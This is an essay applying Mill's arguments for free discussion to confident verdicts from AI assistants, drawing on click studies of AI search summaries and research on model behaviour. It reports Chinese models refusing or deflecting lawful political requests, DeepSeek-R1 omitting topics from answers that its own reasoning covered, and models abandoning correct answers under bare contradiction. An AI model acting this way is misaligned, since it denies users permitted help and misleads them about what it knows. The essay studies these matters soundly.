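# Mill's three arguments for free discussion and confident answers from AI

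## What did Mill argue, and what is an AI verdict?

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) published *On Liberty* in 1859. Its second chapter, "Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion", defends everyone's freedom to hold and express opinions, including those that nearly everyone else thinks false. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, calls the essay's case for free speech the most widely read and closely studied ever written.

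Mill argued against silencing people. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini silences no one when it answers a question. If a user asks whether raising the minimum wage causes job losses and the assistant says yes or no, anyone who disagrees can still say so. But a single assistant may give its answer to more people than any nineteenth-century censor could reach, and some of them may not look for other answers. Whether Mill's reasons against silencing also count against an assistant's answers depends on what those reasons are.

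### Mill's target

Mill wrote against two kinds of pressure, which he calls "legal penalties" and "the moral coercion of public opinion" in the first chapter of *On Liberty*. Silencing means stopping people from expressing or hearing an opinion, whether by law or by social pressure.

Legal penalties for opinion still existed in Mill's England. In the summer of 1857 a court in Cornwall sentenced Thomas Pooley to twenty-one months in prison for saying offensive things about Christianity and writing them on a gate. At about the same time the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, turned away two jurors who said they had no religious belief. Mill regarded such cases as relics. He feared social stigma more, because it reached people whom no judge would have punished. Anyone who needed the good will of others to earn a living could lose that living over an opinion, and so had reason to keep quiet.

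Mill argued that silencing an opinion robs "the human race", and that those who reject the opinion lose more than those who hold it. If the opinion is right, they lose the chance to give up an error. If it is wrong, they lose the clearer view of the truth that comes from seeing it collide with a mistake. Mill based his case on utility, by which he meant the lasting interests of human beings as creatures who can improve, and declined to appeal to any abstract right to speak. His arguments are therefore claims about what happens to people's beliefs when opposition disappears, and evidence can strengthen or weaken them.

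Mill discussed freedom of opinion before liberty of action for a tactical reason. Most of his readers already accepted free speech to some extent, and he thought that once they understood the grounds for it, they would see that the same grounds applied much more widely.

### Three arguments and four grounds

Mill's chapter has three parts. Macleod (2021), in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, sets them out as cases in which the opinion somebody wants to silence is true, false, or partly true. Since every opinion falls under one of these, Mill can conclude that nobody should suppress discussion of any opinion.

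Mill starts with the fallibility argument. Anyone who wants to silence an opinion may be wrong about it, however certain they feel, and people discover their errors only through experience and through discussing what it shows. Forbidding that discussion assumes infallibility, by which Mill means deciding a question for others without letting them hear the other side. Nobody is entitled to do that, so nobody should silence an opinion because they believe it is false.

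Mill then supposes that the received opinion, his term for the view generally accepted at a given time and place, is true and that the dissenters are mistaken. In his dead-dogma argument for this case, he argues that people who never hear a true belief contested forget first the reasons for it and then what it means. False opinions prevent this by challenging the belief, so people should be free to express even false opinions.

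The partial-truth argument covers what Mill considered the most common case, in which opposing opinions each contain part of the truth. The received opinion seldom contains all of it, and the dissenting opinion often contains some of what is missing. People discover the missing part only when the two sides argue openly, so silencing the dissenter loses that truth along with the dissenter's errors.

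At the end of the chapter Mill restates his three arguments as "four distinct grounds". He splits the dead-dogma argument into two grounds, one for each kind of loss. He also moves the partial-truth argument from last place to second, so that the summary runs from opinions that may be wholly true, through those that are partly true, to those that are wholly false.

Mill argued that people who forget why a belief is true will in time lose its meaning too. They go on repeating the words with respect but no longer connect them with anything they might do. He treated this as a separate loss because someone might otherwise reply that forgetting the grounds does no moral harm, since the belief still shapes how people live. People who have lost only the grounds of a belief cannot defend it, but once they lose its meaning they no longer really hold it, whatever they say when asked.

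Modern writers count Mill's grounds for free discussion differently. Blasi lists four. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) lists three and uses them as the framework for designing a prototype AI tool meant to help people engage with moral views far from their own.

### Two modern readings

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Brink sorts the four grounds by the good that free discussion is supposed to do.

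Two of Mill's three arguments, those from fallibility and partial truth, belong to what Brink calls the truth-tracking rationale. On this view, free discussion is valuable because it leads people to true beliefs more reliably than censorship does. Brink adds that the sensible aim is a high ratio of true beliefs to false ones, since someone who wanted only as many true beliefs as possible could believe everything, including a great many falsehoods. On the truth-tracking rationale, free discussion is the policy that best raises this ratio.

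Both halves of the dead-dogma argument belong to the deliberative rationale, which holds that people need free discussion to reason about their beliefs and understand them. Brink connects this with the old philosophical distinction between true belief and knowledge, which also requires justification. A person can acquire a true belief by indoctrination without exercising any judgement. To justify it, they have to compare it with the alternatives, and hardly anyone can think of all the alternatives and relevant considerations without help from other people.

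| Argument | Place in the chapter | Ground in the closing summary | Brink's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallibility | First | First | Truth-tracking |
| Partial truth | Third | Second | Truth-tracking |
| Dead dogma | Second | Third (lost grounds) and fourth (lost meaning) | Deliberative |

Brink uses an imaginary case to show how much the rationales differ. Suppose the philosophers who rule the city in Plato's *Republic*, and who know far more than its citizens, censored every false belief and no true one. The truth-tracking rationale gives no reason to object, since the citizens end up with an excellent ratio of true beliefs to false. Under the deliberative rationale, the censorship is objectionable because the citizens lose the material they would need to justify what they believe. The obvious AI counterpart is an assistant whose answers are always right.

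Macleod reads "discussion" as Mill's technical term for a practice with its own aim. Mill had described many human practices this way in his *System of Logic*. Medicine aims at health, architecture aims at beautiful or imposing buildings, and each has rules for reaching its aim. Discussion aims at knowledge. For Mill, a person knows something when they hold a true belief, can connect it to its grounds and consequences, and can answer others' objections.

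On Macleod's reading, the chapter therefore gives the rules of one practice and leaves open what to do when knowledge conflicts with some other good. Mill recognised such conflicts. When writing about a libel bill, he opposed letting the press publish even true reports of people's private misconduct. Macleod also points out that Mill never thought free discussion was enough for knowledge, since he knew that people can discuss a matter freely for a long time and still believe something false. Mill wavers between claiming that knowledge is impossible without free discussion and claiming only that free discussion helps, and Macleod leaves that question open.

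The reading also limits what the chapter protects. Because Mill divides opinions into the true, the false and the partly true, his argument applies only to claims that can be true or false. Burning a flag expresses anger or protest without making a claim, so its defence has to come from elsewhere, and Macleod finds one in the essay's third chapter, on individuality. Mill's argument can still cover questions and satirical cartoons, which are neither true nor false, because they can help people think about claims that are. James Gillray's drawing of Pitt and Bonaparte carving up the globe like a pudding made no statement that anyone could check, but it gave its viewers something to consider about the proposed peace. Most important for questions of policy, Mill held that claims about what people ought to do can be assessed by evidence and argument, and so can be true or false.

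Jonathan Riley, another Mill scholar, objects that a narrow definition dangerously empowers the community to decide which speech counts as discussion and regulate the rest. Macleod replies that this does not follow, because whether something is discussion may be an objective matter that is not up to the community. Blasi also favours the narrow reading and illustrates it with one of Mill's own examples. The opinion that corn dealers starve the poor is discussion when a newspaper prints it, but incitement when a speaker delivers it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house.

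On the narrow reading, Mill's arguments can apply to an assistant's answer about vaccines, wages or the law, since each answer contains or invites a claim that can be true or false. It is less clear that every such answer is part of a discussion. Blasi quotes the philosopher Piers Norris Turner, who defines Mill's "discussion" as "joint, reasoned engagement", and a one-word answer offers little to engage with.

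### Three questions and three forms of answer

A verdict is an answer that states which side of a disputed question is right. A qualified answer such as "probably not" is still a verdict. Researchers already treat the stances of language models, the systems behind AI assistants, as measurable. *MillStone* (2025), a benchmark named after and inspired by Mill, asks nine leading models neutrally worded questions about 107 contentious American issues. It presents the questions together with human-written arguments for each side and records how the models' stances change.

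Mill noticed that disputed questions differ in what the dispute is about. In mathematics, he wrote, all the argument is on one side. In natural science, another explanation of the same facts is always possible, and someone has to show why it fails. In morals and politics, most of the case for any opinion consists of answering whatever seems to favour a different one. Three questions illustrate the range for AI verdicts.

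The evidence has settled that the MMR vaccine, which protects children against measles, mumps and rubella, does not cause autism. *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) reports one of the larger tests, in which researchers went through the health records of more than 2.5 million children and found no sign that receiving the vaccine before the age of two raised the risk of an autism diagnosis. People still dispute the answer, including some in high office. In November 2025, Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported that the website of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had changed to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. By August 2026, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026), the American president was publicly blaming childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, while research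 under his own health secretary had produced no evidence of a link. "Settled" therefore has to mean settled by the evidence, whether or not everyone agrees or a government agency endorses the answer.

Whether minimum-wage rises reduce employment is also a question about facts, but economists who know the evidence well disagree about it, and the answer may depend on how large the rise is and where it happens.

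Whether the law should let doctors help seriously ill patients end their lives depends partly on facts, such as how well safeguards work where assisted dying is legal. But two people could agree on every such fact and still disagree about the law, because one gives more weight to a patient's own choice and the other to the danger that old and ill people will be pressured. On Macleod's reading, Mill's argument covers this question just as it covers factual ones.

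An assistant can answer any of these questions in several forms. A bare verdict gives the conclusion without reasons or objections. An argued verdict gives the conclusion with its reasons, the strongest objection and a reply to that objection. A survey answer sets out the positions and draws no conclusion. On the minimum wage they might read like this:

| Form of answer | Possible wording |
|---|---|
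| Bare verdict | No. Moderate rises in the minimum wage do not cost a noticeable number of jobs. |
| Argued verdict | Moderate rises probably cost few jobs. Where one area raises its minimum wage and a similar neighbour does not, employment in the two often moves in much the same way. The strongest objection is that employers adjust slowly, by hiring less or buying machines, so that a short comparison misses the damage. But comparisons that run for several years should pick up much of that damage, and some of them have found little. |
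| Survey answer | Economists disagree. Some find that moderate rises leave employment about where it was, and explain this by the power of employers to hold wages down. Others find losses among teenagers and the least skilled, and expect more as firms automate. Results vary with the size of the rise, the place and the method of comparison. |

An assistant that reached the opposite conclusion could use the same forms. The bare verdict and the argued verdict reach the same conclusion, but the argued verdict also includes what an opponent would say. The survey answer includes this too, but leaves the user to weigh the arguments. Mike Caulfield, writing in The Atlantic, wants assistants to move toward the survey answer. His rule is "no answers from nowhere", and he wants an assistant to map human knowledge and opinion so that users can find their own way. He compares the usual practice to satellite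 navigation, which gets drivers to their destination but teaches them nothing about the area they drove through.

### From the censor to the assistant

Mill concludes from each of his arguments that opinions should not be silenced. Taken as a rule, this conclusion does not apply to an AI verdict, such as an assistant telling a user that raising the minimum wage eliminates few jobs. Economists who disagree can still publish, newspapers can still report their work, and the user can still read it or ask the assistant for the opposing case.

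Mill's premises may still apply to an AI assistant, because he was chiefly concerned with harm to listeners rather than to the silenced speaker. He worried that listeners would go without correction, without part of the truth, or without any understanding of what they believe, and this might happen even if nobody has suppressed anything.

Philosophers of free speech who write about chatbots have mostly asked whose rights are at stake when one produces speech. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, surveys the debate over whether these are the rights of the machine, its developer, or users who want to receive information. A government that wanted to regulate chatbots would need an answer, but that answer would not show whether a confident verdict leaves its readers better or worse informed, or whether they can still say why they believe it.

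Blasi's method is better suited to that question. He breaks *On Liberty* into separate propositions and checks each against the changes from digital technology, such as the greater speed and volume of communication and the weaker position of expert intermediaries. He concludes that the essay still has much to offer. But he is mainly concerned with online platforms and the speakers who use them, and an assistant that answers questions itself is a different kind of intermediary.

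Mill's premises also need to be treated separately, because they depend on silencing to different degrees. The charge of assuming infallibility applies to the act of keeping the other side from being heard. The premise that the received opinion is rarely the whole truth would hold even if no one suppressed other opinions. The dead-dogma argument goes further by requiring actual debate. Mill writes in his closing summary that a true belief turns into prejudice unless it is allowed to be, "and actually is, vigorously and earnestly contested". A country without censorship could fail that condition if its people stopped arguing.

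## Does stating a verdict silence anyone?

Mill expected readers to misunderstand his charge of assuming infallibility. His test case was belief in God, which most of them felt certain of, so they might think he was accusing them of claiming to be infallible. He answered in *On Liberty* that feeling sure of a doctrine is not the same as assuming infallibility. A person can think an opinion false and even wicked without assuming infallibility, provided that other people can hear someone defend it.

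### The case that a verdict is ordinary discussion

By this test, an assistant that says moderate minimum-wage rises eliminate few jobs has done nothing wrong, because it has stopped nobody from contesting that opinion. Mill saw a great difference between presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, and assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation. A verdict that people remain free to contest is at most a presumption of the first kind.

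Mill also thought discussion needs people who say what they believe. Few facts "tell their own story", he wrote, and people correct their mistakes only when somebody puts the facts and arguments in front of them. He wanted people to hear the arguments against an opinion from those who believe them and "defend them in earnest". He even welcomed one-sided advocates of neglected truths, because he thought they tend to be the most energetic. He gave plenty of verdicts himself. In the same chapter, he told a largely Christian public that Christian morality, as the churches taught it, was incomplete and one-sided.

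In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that when someone is about to do something unwise that harms nobody else, others may reason with them, persuade them or plead with them, but may not force them. If hearing an argument about how to live leaves a person free, hearing one about wages presumably does too.

An assistant that leaves out the other side is still arguing rather than silencing anyone. Mill ranked suppressing facts or arguments, and misrepresenting the opposite opinion, among the gravest offences in a controversy. But he thought the law should leave them alone because people so often commit them in good faith. On this view, an assistant that gives a one-sided account of the minimum wage is arguing badly and deserves criticism.

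The weak point in this defence is that Mill's discussions took place where other people could join in. If a newspaper prints that the minimum wage does not cause job losses, an economist who disagrees can read the article and write to the newspaper. An assistant usually gives its answer in a private conversation, so the economist does not know about it and cannot reach the person who read it.

### The effects of silencing without a censor

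Mill thought a society could suppress opinions without censors. Blasi quotes his warning, from the first chapter, of "a social tyranny more formidable than many kinds of political oppression", because it reaches further into the details of life and leaves fewer ways to escape. In the second chapter, Mill writes that social intolerance "kills no one, roots out no opinions", but that people learn to disguise what they think. Unpopular ideas survive in small circles of studious people and never influence the general affairs of the country.

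An assistant that states a verdict is not a social tyrant in this sense. Mill's dissenters kept quiet because they feared losing their livelihoods, and a chatbot's opinion on the minimum wage threatens nobody's job. But it could still help produce the outcome Mill described. Economists who think that minimum-wage rises destroy jobs might go on publishing in journals, while most people who ask about the subject get a one-line answer that never mentions those economists.

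Another of Mill's remarks fits this case better, because it does not depend on fear. He thought the "quiet suppression of half" of the truth a greater evil than violent conflict between its parts. He wrote that there is always hope when people have to listen to both sides, and that errors harden into prejudices when they attend to only one. He conceded that open debate often makes committed partisans worse, but thought it benefits calmer bystanders. Many people who ask an assistant a question are probably bystanders of this kind. Mill concluded that truth has a chance only if each side finds advocates and is "so advocated as to be listened to". Freedom to publish ensures that each side has advocates, but not that people listen to them.

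Blasi considers Mill's attention to private control of opinion one of the least dated parts of the essay. He argues that some private bodies can now shape public opinion at least as much as the law does, and he gives the access policies of the largest social media platforms as an example. Earlier publishers also wanted profit, but this conflicted less with informing readers than it does for companies that choose material to attract clicks. Blasi also describes "flooding", in which a mass of messages drowns out a speaker whom nobody has forbidden to speak.

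Flooding is a problem for Mill because the flood may consist of sincere opinions, which his principles protect. Blasi thinks the only effective remedy consistent with Mill is probably an audience that refuses to be swayed by volume. He adds that Mill approved of private pressure when it enforced honesty and fairness on every side of an argument, but feared it when it enforced the majority's views. An assistant could exert either kind of pressure, by insisting on evidence from everyone or by repeating the received opinion to everyone who asks.

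If the remedy lies with the audience, it matters whether people who get an answer from an AI go on to read anything else.

### Do people look further after an AI answer?

The best evidence comes from Google Search, which since 2024 has placed AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches that month, and 18% of these produced a summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary and in 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

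Searches that produce summaries tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, so people might have clicked less after them anyway. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same data by controlling for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The differences in clicking remained. They did not claim that the summaries caused these differences, because the summaries were not assigned at random.

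Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned whether people saw AI Overviews. In January 2026 they had 1,065 American users install a browser extension. For one group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, while a control group saw Google as usual. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. Where one appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a drop of 38%, and searches that ended without a click became a third more common. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as one would expect if the overviews caused the difference. In a later summary with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks.

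Removing the overviews did not change how satisfied people were with their searches. If people in either group were missing something useful, they did not notice it.

A third group went to Google's AI Mode, a chat interface that is more like an assistant. Those who stayed clicked through to outside sites much less than the control group did. But many participants dropped out or got around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

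These figures overstate how much opposing argument people have lost to AI, because most searches never led to a click on a result anyway. In Pew's data, about two-thirds of searches ended with the user staying on Google or leaving without following a link, though fewer than a fifth produced an AI summary. UCLA Anderson Review cites a similar finding from the research firm SparkToro, that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website.

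The averages also cover all kinds of searches, many of which have no other side to miss. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) points out that Google does not publish its criteria for showing or withholding overviews, so it is hard to tell whether disputed questions are more or less common among searches with overviews than among searches in general. A click also may not expose the reader to a new opposing view, because the page may agree with the summary or the summary may already have described both sides. And someone using a chat assistant can ask for the opposing case without clicking on anything. The experiment does show that an AI answer leads people to consult fewer other sources, so more depends on what the answer itself includes.

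### Models that withhold political content

Some developers do silence some views, because the state requires it. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the rules China introduced in 2023. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

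Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese-developed models refused between 10% and 60% of the time. None of the five models from elsewhere refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general weakness in the Chinese models cannot explain all of it.

Some replies were worse than refusals. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons work. Asked about internet censorship, a model replied that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. That answer comes close to a verdict with the other side removed, whereas a plain refusal gives no verdict on which side is right. Pan and Xu observe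 that users may find this kind of suppression harder to recognise than a blocked page, because they have received a reply.

Sometimes the model has the material that its answer leaves out. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara could compare the two in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They asked it to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored elsewhere. Twelve produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11%, the reasoning used key terms from the question but the final answer contained none of them. This happened with none of the 20 uncensored topics they used for comparison. Counting key terms is a rough method, since an answer can discuss a subject in other words, but the results show that the omissions were not always due to ignorance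 of the topic.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The table gives the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

| Where the developer is based | Request set in China | Same request set in another country | Same request set in an invented place |
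|---|---|---|---|
| China (four models) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| United States (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, one of the Chinese models, offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models refused requests to organise people most often, even in support of the government. But they also refused 42% of the requests that criticised a government without asking for help organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected more often than they refused outright, so a count of refusals would miss much of what they withheld. Liu and colleagues note that outsiders can find and count the posts that a platform deletes, but only the user sees a refusal.

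Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pan and Xu claim to have shown that Chinese regulation caused the gaps they measured. Training data may explain part of the gaps, and the American models also became more cautious when a request concerned China. But Chinese rules do require developers to withhold some political content, even if it is unclear what share of the refusals they explain.

Censorship can also affect a model whose developer withholds nothing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Pan and Xu suggest one possible reason, which is that decades of censorship have removed certain subjects from the Chinese-language text used to train models. A model trained on what is left may give a one-sided verdict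 because of silencing that took place years before the model existed.

### Three conditions under which a verdict works like silencing

An assistant's verdict comes closest to censorship when the assistant withholds the other side even on request. This meets Mill's definition of assuming infallibility, whether or not the verdict is correct. Suppose an assistant says, rightly, that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism, and then refuses to explain why some people believe it does. Mill thought people could not have been so sure of Newton's physics if nobody had been allowed to question it, and the same holds for vaccine research. An assistant that refused to set out the case for legalising assisted dying because the subject involves suicide would also be assuming infallibility, however good its developer's motives.

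The damage a refusal does depends on what else the user can reach. Someone in London whose assistant refuses to answer can open a different one. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023, and the services registered there must all follow the same content rules.

A verdict can also work like silencing without anyone forbidding anything, but only if it leaves out the opposing case and few people look elsewhere. This is Mill's quiet suppression. Only a bare verdict can have this effect, because an argued verdict and a survey answer both mention the opposing case.

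Of the three example questions, the one about the minimum wage carries the greatest risk that a verdict will keep the user from learning of opposing views. A user who reads that moderate rises don't noticeably reduce employment may never have heard of the economists who find job losses, and so has no reason to ask about them. People who ask whether the MMR vaccine causes autism have usually heard the claim already, which may be why they are asking. The risk for assisted dying is somewhere in between, because nearly everyone knows that people disagree about it, but a bare verdict in favour could still leave out an argument the user has not considered, such as that a change in the law might put pressure on old and ill people.

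The remaining condition is that nearly every available source gives the same verdict. A user who looks further finds the first answer again and may take the repetition for confirmation. Agreement is harmless when it results from evidence that anyone can inspect, as it does among researchers who have looked for a link between the MMR vaccine and autism and found none. The condition does not hold on that question in the United States anyway, since a government website has carried the opposite suggestion. Economists have not reached such agreement on the minimum wage, so if all the leading assistants gave the same answer, something other than the evidence would have produced the uniformity. The same would be true of a uniform verdict on assisted dying, which the facts alone cannot settle. Benchmarks such as MillStone have begun to measure how often leading models take the same side.

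Newspapers and encyclopedias also decide what to leave out, and hardly anyone would call an editorial against a minimum-wage rise censorship. So not every one-sided verdict silences someone. The three conditions apply to older media as well, and a town whose only newspaper refused to print letters from one side would meet at least two of them. An assistant does better than a newspaper in one respect, because a reader can ask it for the opposing case and get it in seconds.

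The comparison is weaker in other respects. Readers often know which way a newspaper leans, a rival may print the opposite, and critics can see what it published. A Wikipedia article is the same for every reader, lists its sources, and has a public page where readers can dispute it. An assistant's answers vary with the user and the wording of the question, and outsiders see few of them.

AI answers also draw readers away from the other sources. Pew found that Wikipedia was among the sites that Google's summaries cited most often. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) used Wikipedia's records of where its visitors come from and found that the summaries reduced the site's traffic from search engines. Someone who reads only the summary gets a selection from an article that is itself a selection. The median summary in Pew's sample was 67 words long, so a summary may leave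 out an objection that Wikipedia's editors thought worth a paragraph.

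## Does the fallibility argument hold against a speaker who only asserts?

An assistant that gives a verdict and sets out the other side for anyone who asks does not assume infallibility as Mill defines it. Its verdict may still be wrong, though, and Mill's fallibility argument starts from the fact that anyone's opinion may be wrong. Part of the argument could therefore apply to a speaker who silences nobody. Which part depends on where Mill brings silencing into the argument.

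### The argument in six steps

Mill did not number his premises, but the blogger thiagovscoelho (2022) does so in *Assumption of infallibility* and gives the passages behind most of them. The version below follows a similar outline but adds Mill's account of how people correct their mistakes.

1. Everyone is fallible, so any opinion may be false, however certain its holder feels.
2. People can correct their errors, but only through experience and discussion.
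3. So a person is justified in acting on an opinion only if others are completely free to contradict and disprove it.
4. Anyone who silences an opinion acts on a belief about it, such as the belief that it is false or that it does harm.
5. Silencing the opinion takes away other people's freedom to contradict that belief.
6. So anyone who silences an opinion acts on a belief without meeting the condition that would justify acting on it.

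Mill supported the first step with history. The Athenians who condemned Socrates for impiety and immorality honestly thought him guilty. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius had better grounds than almost anyone for thinking himself the most enlightened man of his time, yet he persecuted Christians. Mill also noticed that people who distrust their own judgement usually trust "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or class. He thought it was an accident which world they trusted, since the same causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Beijing.

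The fourth step also covers censors who make no claim about truth. A government might ban an opinion as dangerous and deny that it is judging whether the opinion is true. Mill answered in *On Liberty* that the usefulness of an opinion is as disputable as its truth. He added that people cannot debate whether a belief is useful if nobody may argue that it is false, because "the truth of an opinion is part of its utility".

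Mill then raised an objection to his own argument. Governments have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should never tax or fight. People have to act on fallible judgement, and if the risk of error were a reason not to act, they would neglect all their interests and duties. A government that bans an opinion it sincerely believes to be false and harmful seems to be acting on its best judgement, as it does when it sets a tax.

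Mill replied that the censor assumes "very much more". By preventing other people from refuting an opinion the censor holds true, the censor removes the reason for confidence in it. Opponents of a bad tax can still explain why it is bad, and a later government can repeal it, but a ban on an opinion suppresses the arguments that would show the ban to be a mistake.

This reply rests on the third step, which thiagovscoelho considers the most contentious. Mill argued for it by explaining why human opinions and conduct are, on the whole, fairly reasonable. He credited people's ability to correct their mistakes, not their intelligence. He wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and that even the eminent people of past generations held many opinions that later generations found to be false. If human judgement owes all its value to the ability to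 correct mistakes, people should rely on it only when "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at ...".

### Can a censor admit to being fallible?

Philosophers have tended to dismiss Mill's claim that all silencing assumes infallibility. David Brink gives the main criticism in *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*. A censor can admit that he may be mistaken and still insist that he must act on the best available evidence, as a doctor does when prescribing a drug.

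Mill could answer, Brink suggests, that people who take their own fallibility seriously will usually keep discussion open, even about possibilities that look improbable. Brink thinks this answer works against a censor who bans whatever seems implausible or offensive, but fails against a more cautious one. Suppose a government banned only opinions that clear, compelling and stable evidence contradicts, such as that the Earth is flat. Its citizens would probably end up with a higher ratio of true beliefs to false ones. Someone could use the same argument to defend a ban on claiming that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

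Piers Norris Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, a guide to a set of essays on Mill and free speech, reads Mill's charge of infallibility as aimed at censors who restrict discussion indefinitely. Such a censor decides the question for everyone who will face it later, including people with evidence that nobody has yet. He claims to know better than all of them, and only an infallible person could be entitled to do that. This answers Brink's modest censor, who may be right to act on today's evidence but has no grounds for thinking that later evidence will support the same decision. The answer is more persuasive for the minimum wage, on which economists keep producing new evidence, than for the shape of the Earth. It also explains why Mill could allow, as Turner points out, some temporary restrictions in "moments of panic".

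Alexander Brown (2010), in *On behalf of J. S. Mill's 'Assumption of Infallibility' Argument*, defends the argument differently. In thiagovscoelho's summary of the paper, Brown holds that assuming infallibility requires both a feeling of certainty and an attempt to silence. The censor may feel sure that an opinion is false, or that he has a moral right to suppress it, for instance because suppression is useful or because a majority voted for it. Brown's example of the second kind of certainty comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who imagined a government stopping a misanthropic inventor from broadcasting a recipe for making nerve gas at home. The government can feel sure of its right to stop him without thinking that the recipe is wrong.

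The blogger thinks that Brown's version concedes too much. Suppose a government bans denial of the Holocaust but lets people debate whether the ban is useful. Everyone is free to contest the belief the government is acting on, so it seems to meet Mill's own condition for acting on a belief. If Brown still calls this an assumption of infallibility, the phrase no longer refers to a failure to allow for error. Mill could reply, as he did about usefulness, that people cannot properly debate the ban if nobody may argue that the banned opinion is true. But Brown, according to thiagovscoelho, rejects that step. Brown's definition shows that Mill's phrase can apply to a modest censor, but it does not by itself explain what that censor has done wrong.

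Haworth (2007), in *On Mill, Infallibility, and Freedom of Expression*, concedes more to the critics. He accepts that Mill's claim about infallibility is open to many objections, but argues that they do not defeat its anti-authoritarian core.

These defences support Mill's charge against censors, but they don't extend it to a speaker who only asserts. If assuming infallibility requires silencing, as Brown holds, an assistant cannot assume infallibility just by being confident. Turner's reading gives the same result, because telling someone today that moderate minimum-wage rises cause few job losses does not restrict what anyone may argue in ten years.

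### A condition on reliance

The first three steps of the argument do not mention silencing. Finocchiaro's *Mill's On Liberty and Argumentation Theory* reconstructs Mill's opening argument as two claims, that free discussion enables people to determine whether an opinion is true and that denying it amounts to assuming infallibility. Only the second claim depends on there being a censor. Even without one, Mill's reasoning implies that a judgement deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are at hand.

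This condition applies to doctors, encyclopedias and newspapers as much as to AI assistants, and an assistant does not fail it merely by answering firmly. Mill thought a person's judgement comes to deserve trust when they listen to everything others can say against it, accept whatever is right in the criticism, and explain to themselves what is wrong with the rest. In his view, people who have done this may act without hesitation and may even trust their own judgement above that of a multitude who have not.

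There is a good case that most AI verdicts pass Mill's test, because the claims have been open to public challenge even when the conversation is private. Mill wrote that the beliefs people have most reason to hold rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". For decades, economists have publicly attacked and defended the claim that moderate minimum-wage rises eliminate few jobs, so an assistant that repeats it is repeating something that many people have had the opportunity to refute. The finding that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism has also been through a long public test, and that test is no weaker when a machine reports the result.

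But a verdict also contains a judgement about where the balance of a dispute lies, and the assistant makes that judgement in a private conversation, where outside experts cannot criticise it. The problem is greater when the user asks about something nobody has debated in public, such as whether a particular rise would close restaurants in a particular town. Then the user may be the only person able to object, so it matters how the assistant responds to an objection.

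### What happens when a user objects

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, September 2026), a study led from the University of Edinburgh, tested 14 models with 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. Some questions had a single correct answer, while others asked for an explanation or advice. The researchers then challenged each answer, for instance by calling it false or baseless, or by telling the model it was not qualified to advise. They put each challenge in mild, medium and strong forms, which gave them 32,340 replies.

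The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, softened it in 18%, abandoned it in 15%, and replaced it with a different claim in fewer than 2%. The researchers applied template challenges whatever the model had answered, so the 65% figure is not good evidence of stubbornness. A model that had correctly named a capital city could still be told that this was completely false. On the questions with a single correct answer, about 96% of first answers were right, so a model that gave way on one of these was usually giving up a correct answer.

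Mill thought that mistaken opinions yield to "fact and argument", and the templates contain neither. A model that keeps its answer when merely contradicted may or may not change it when given a good objection. To find out, researchers would need to give models good and bad arguments against both right and wrong answers, and see which arguments changed the answers.

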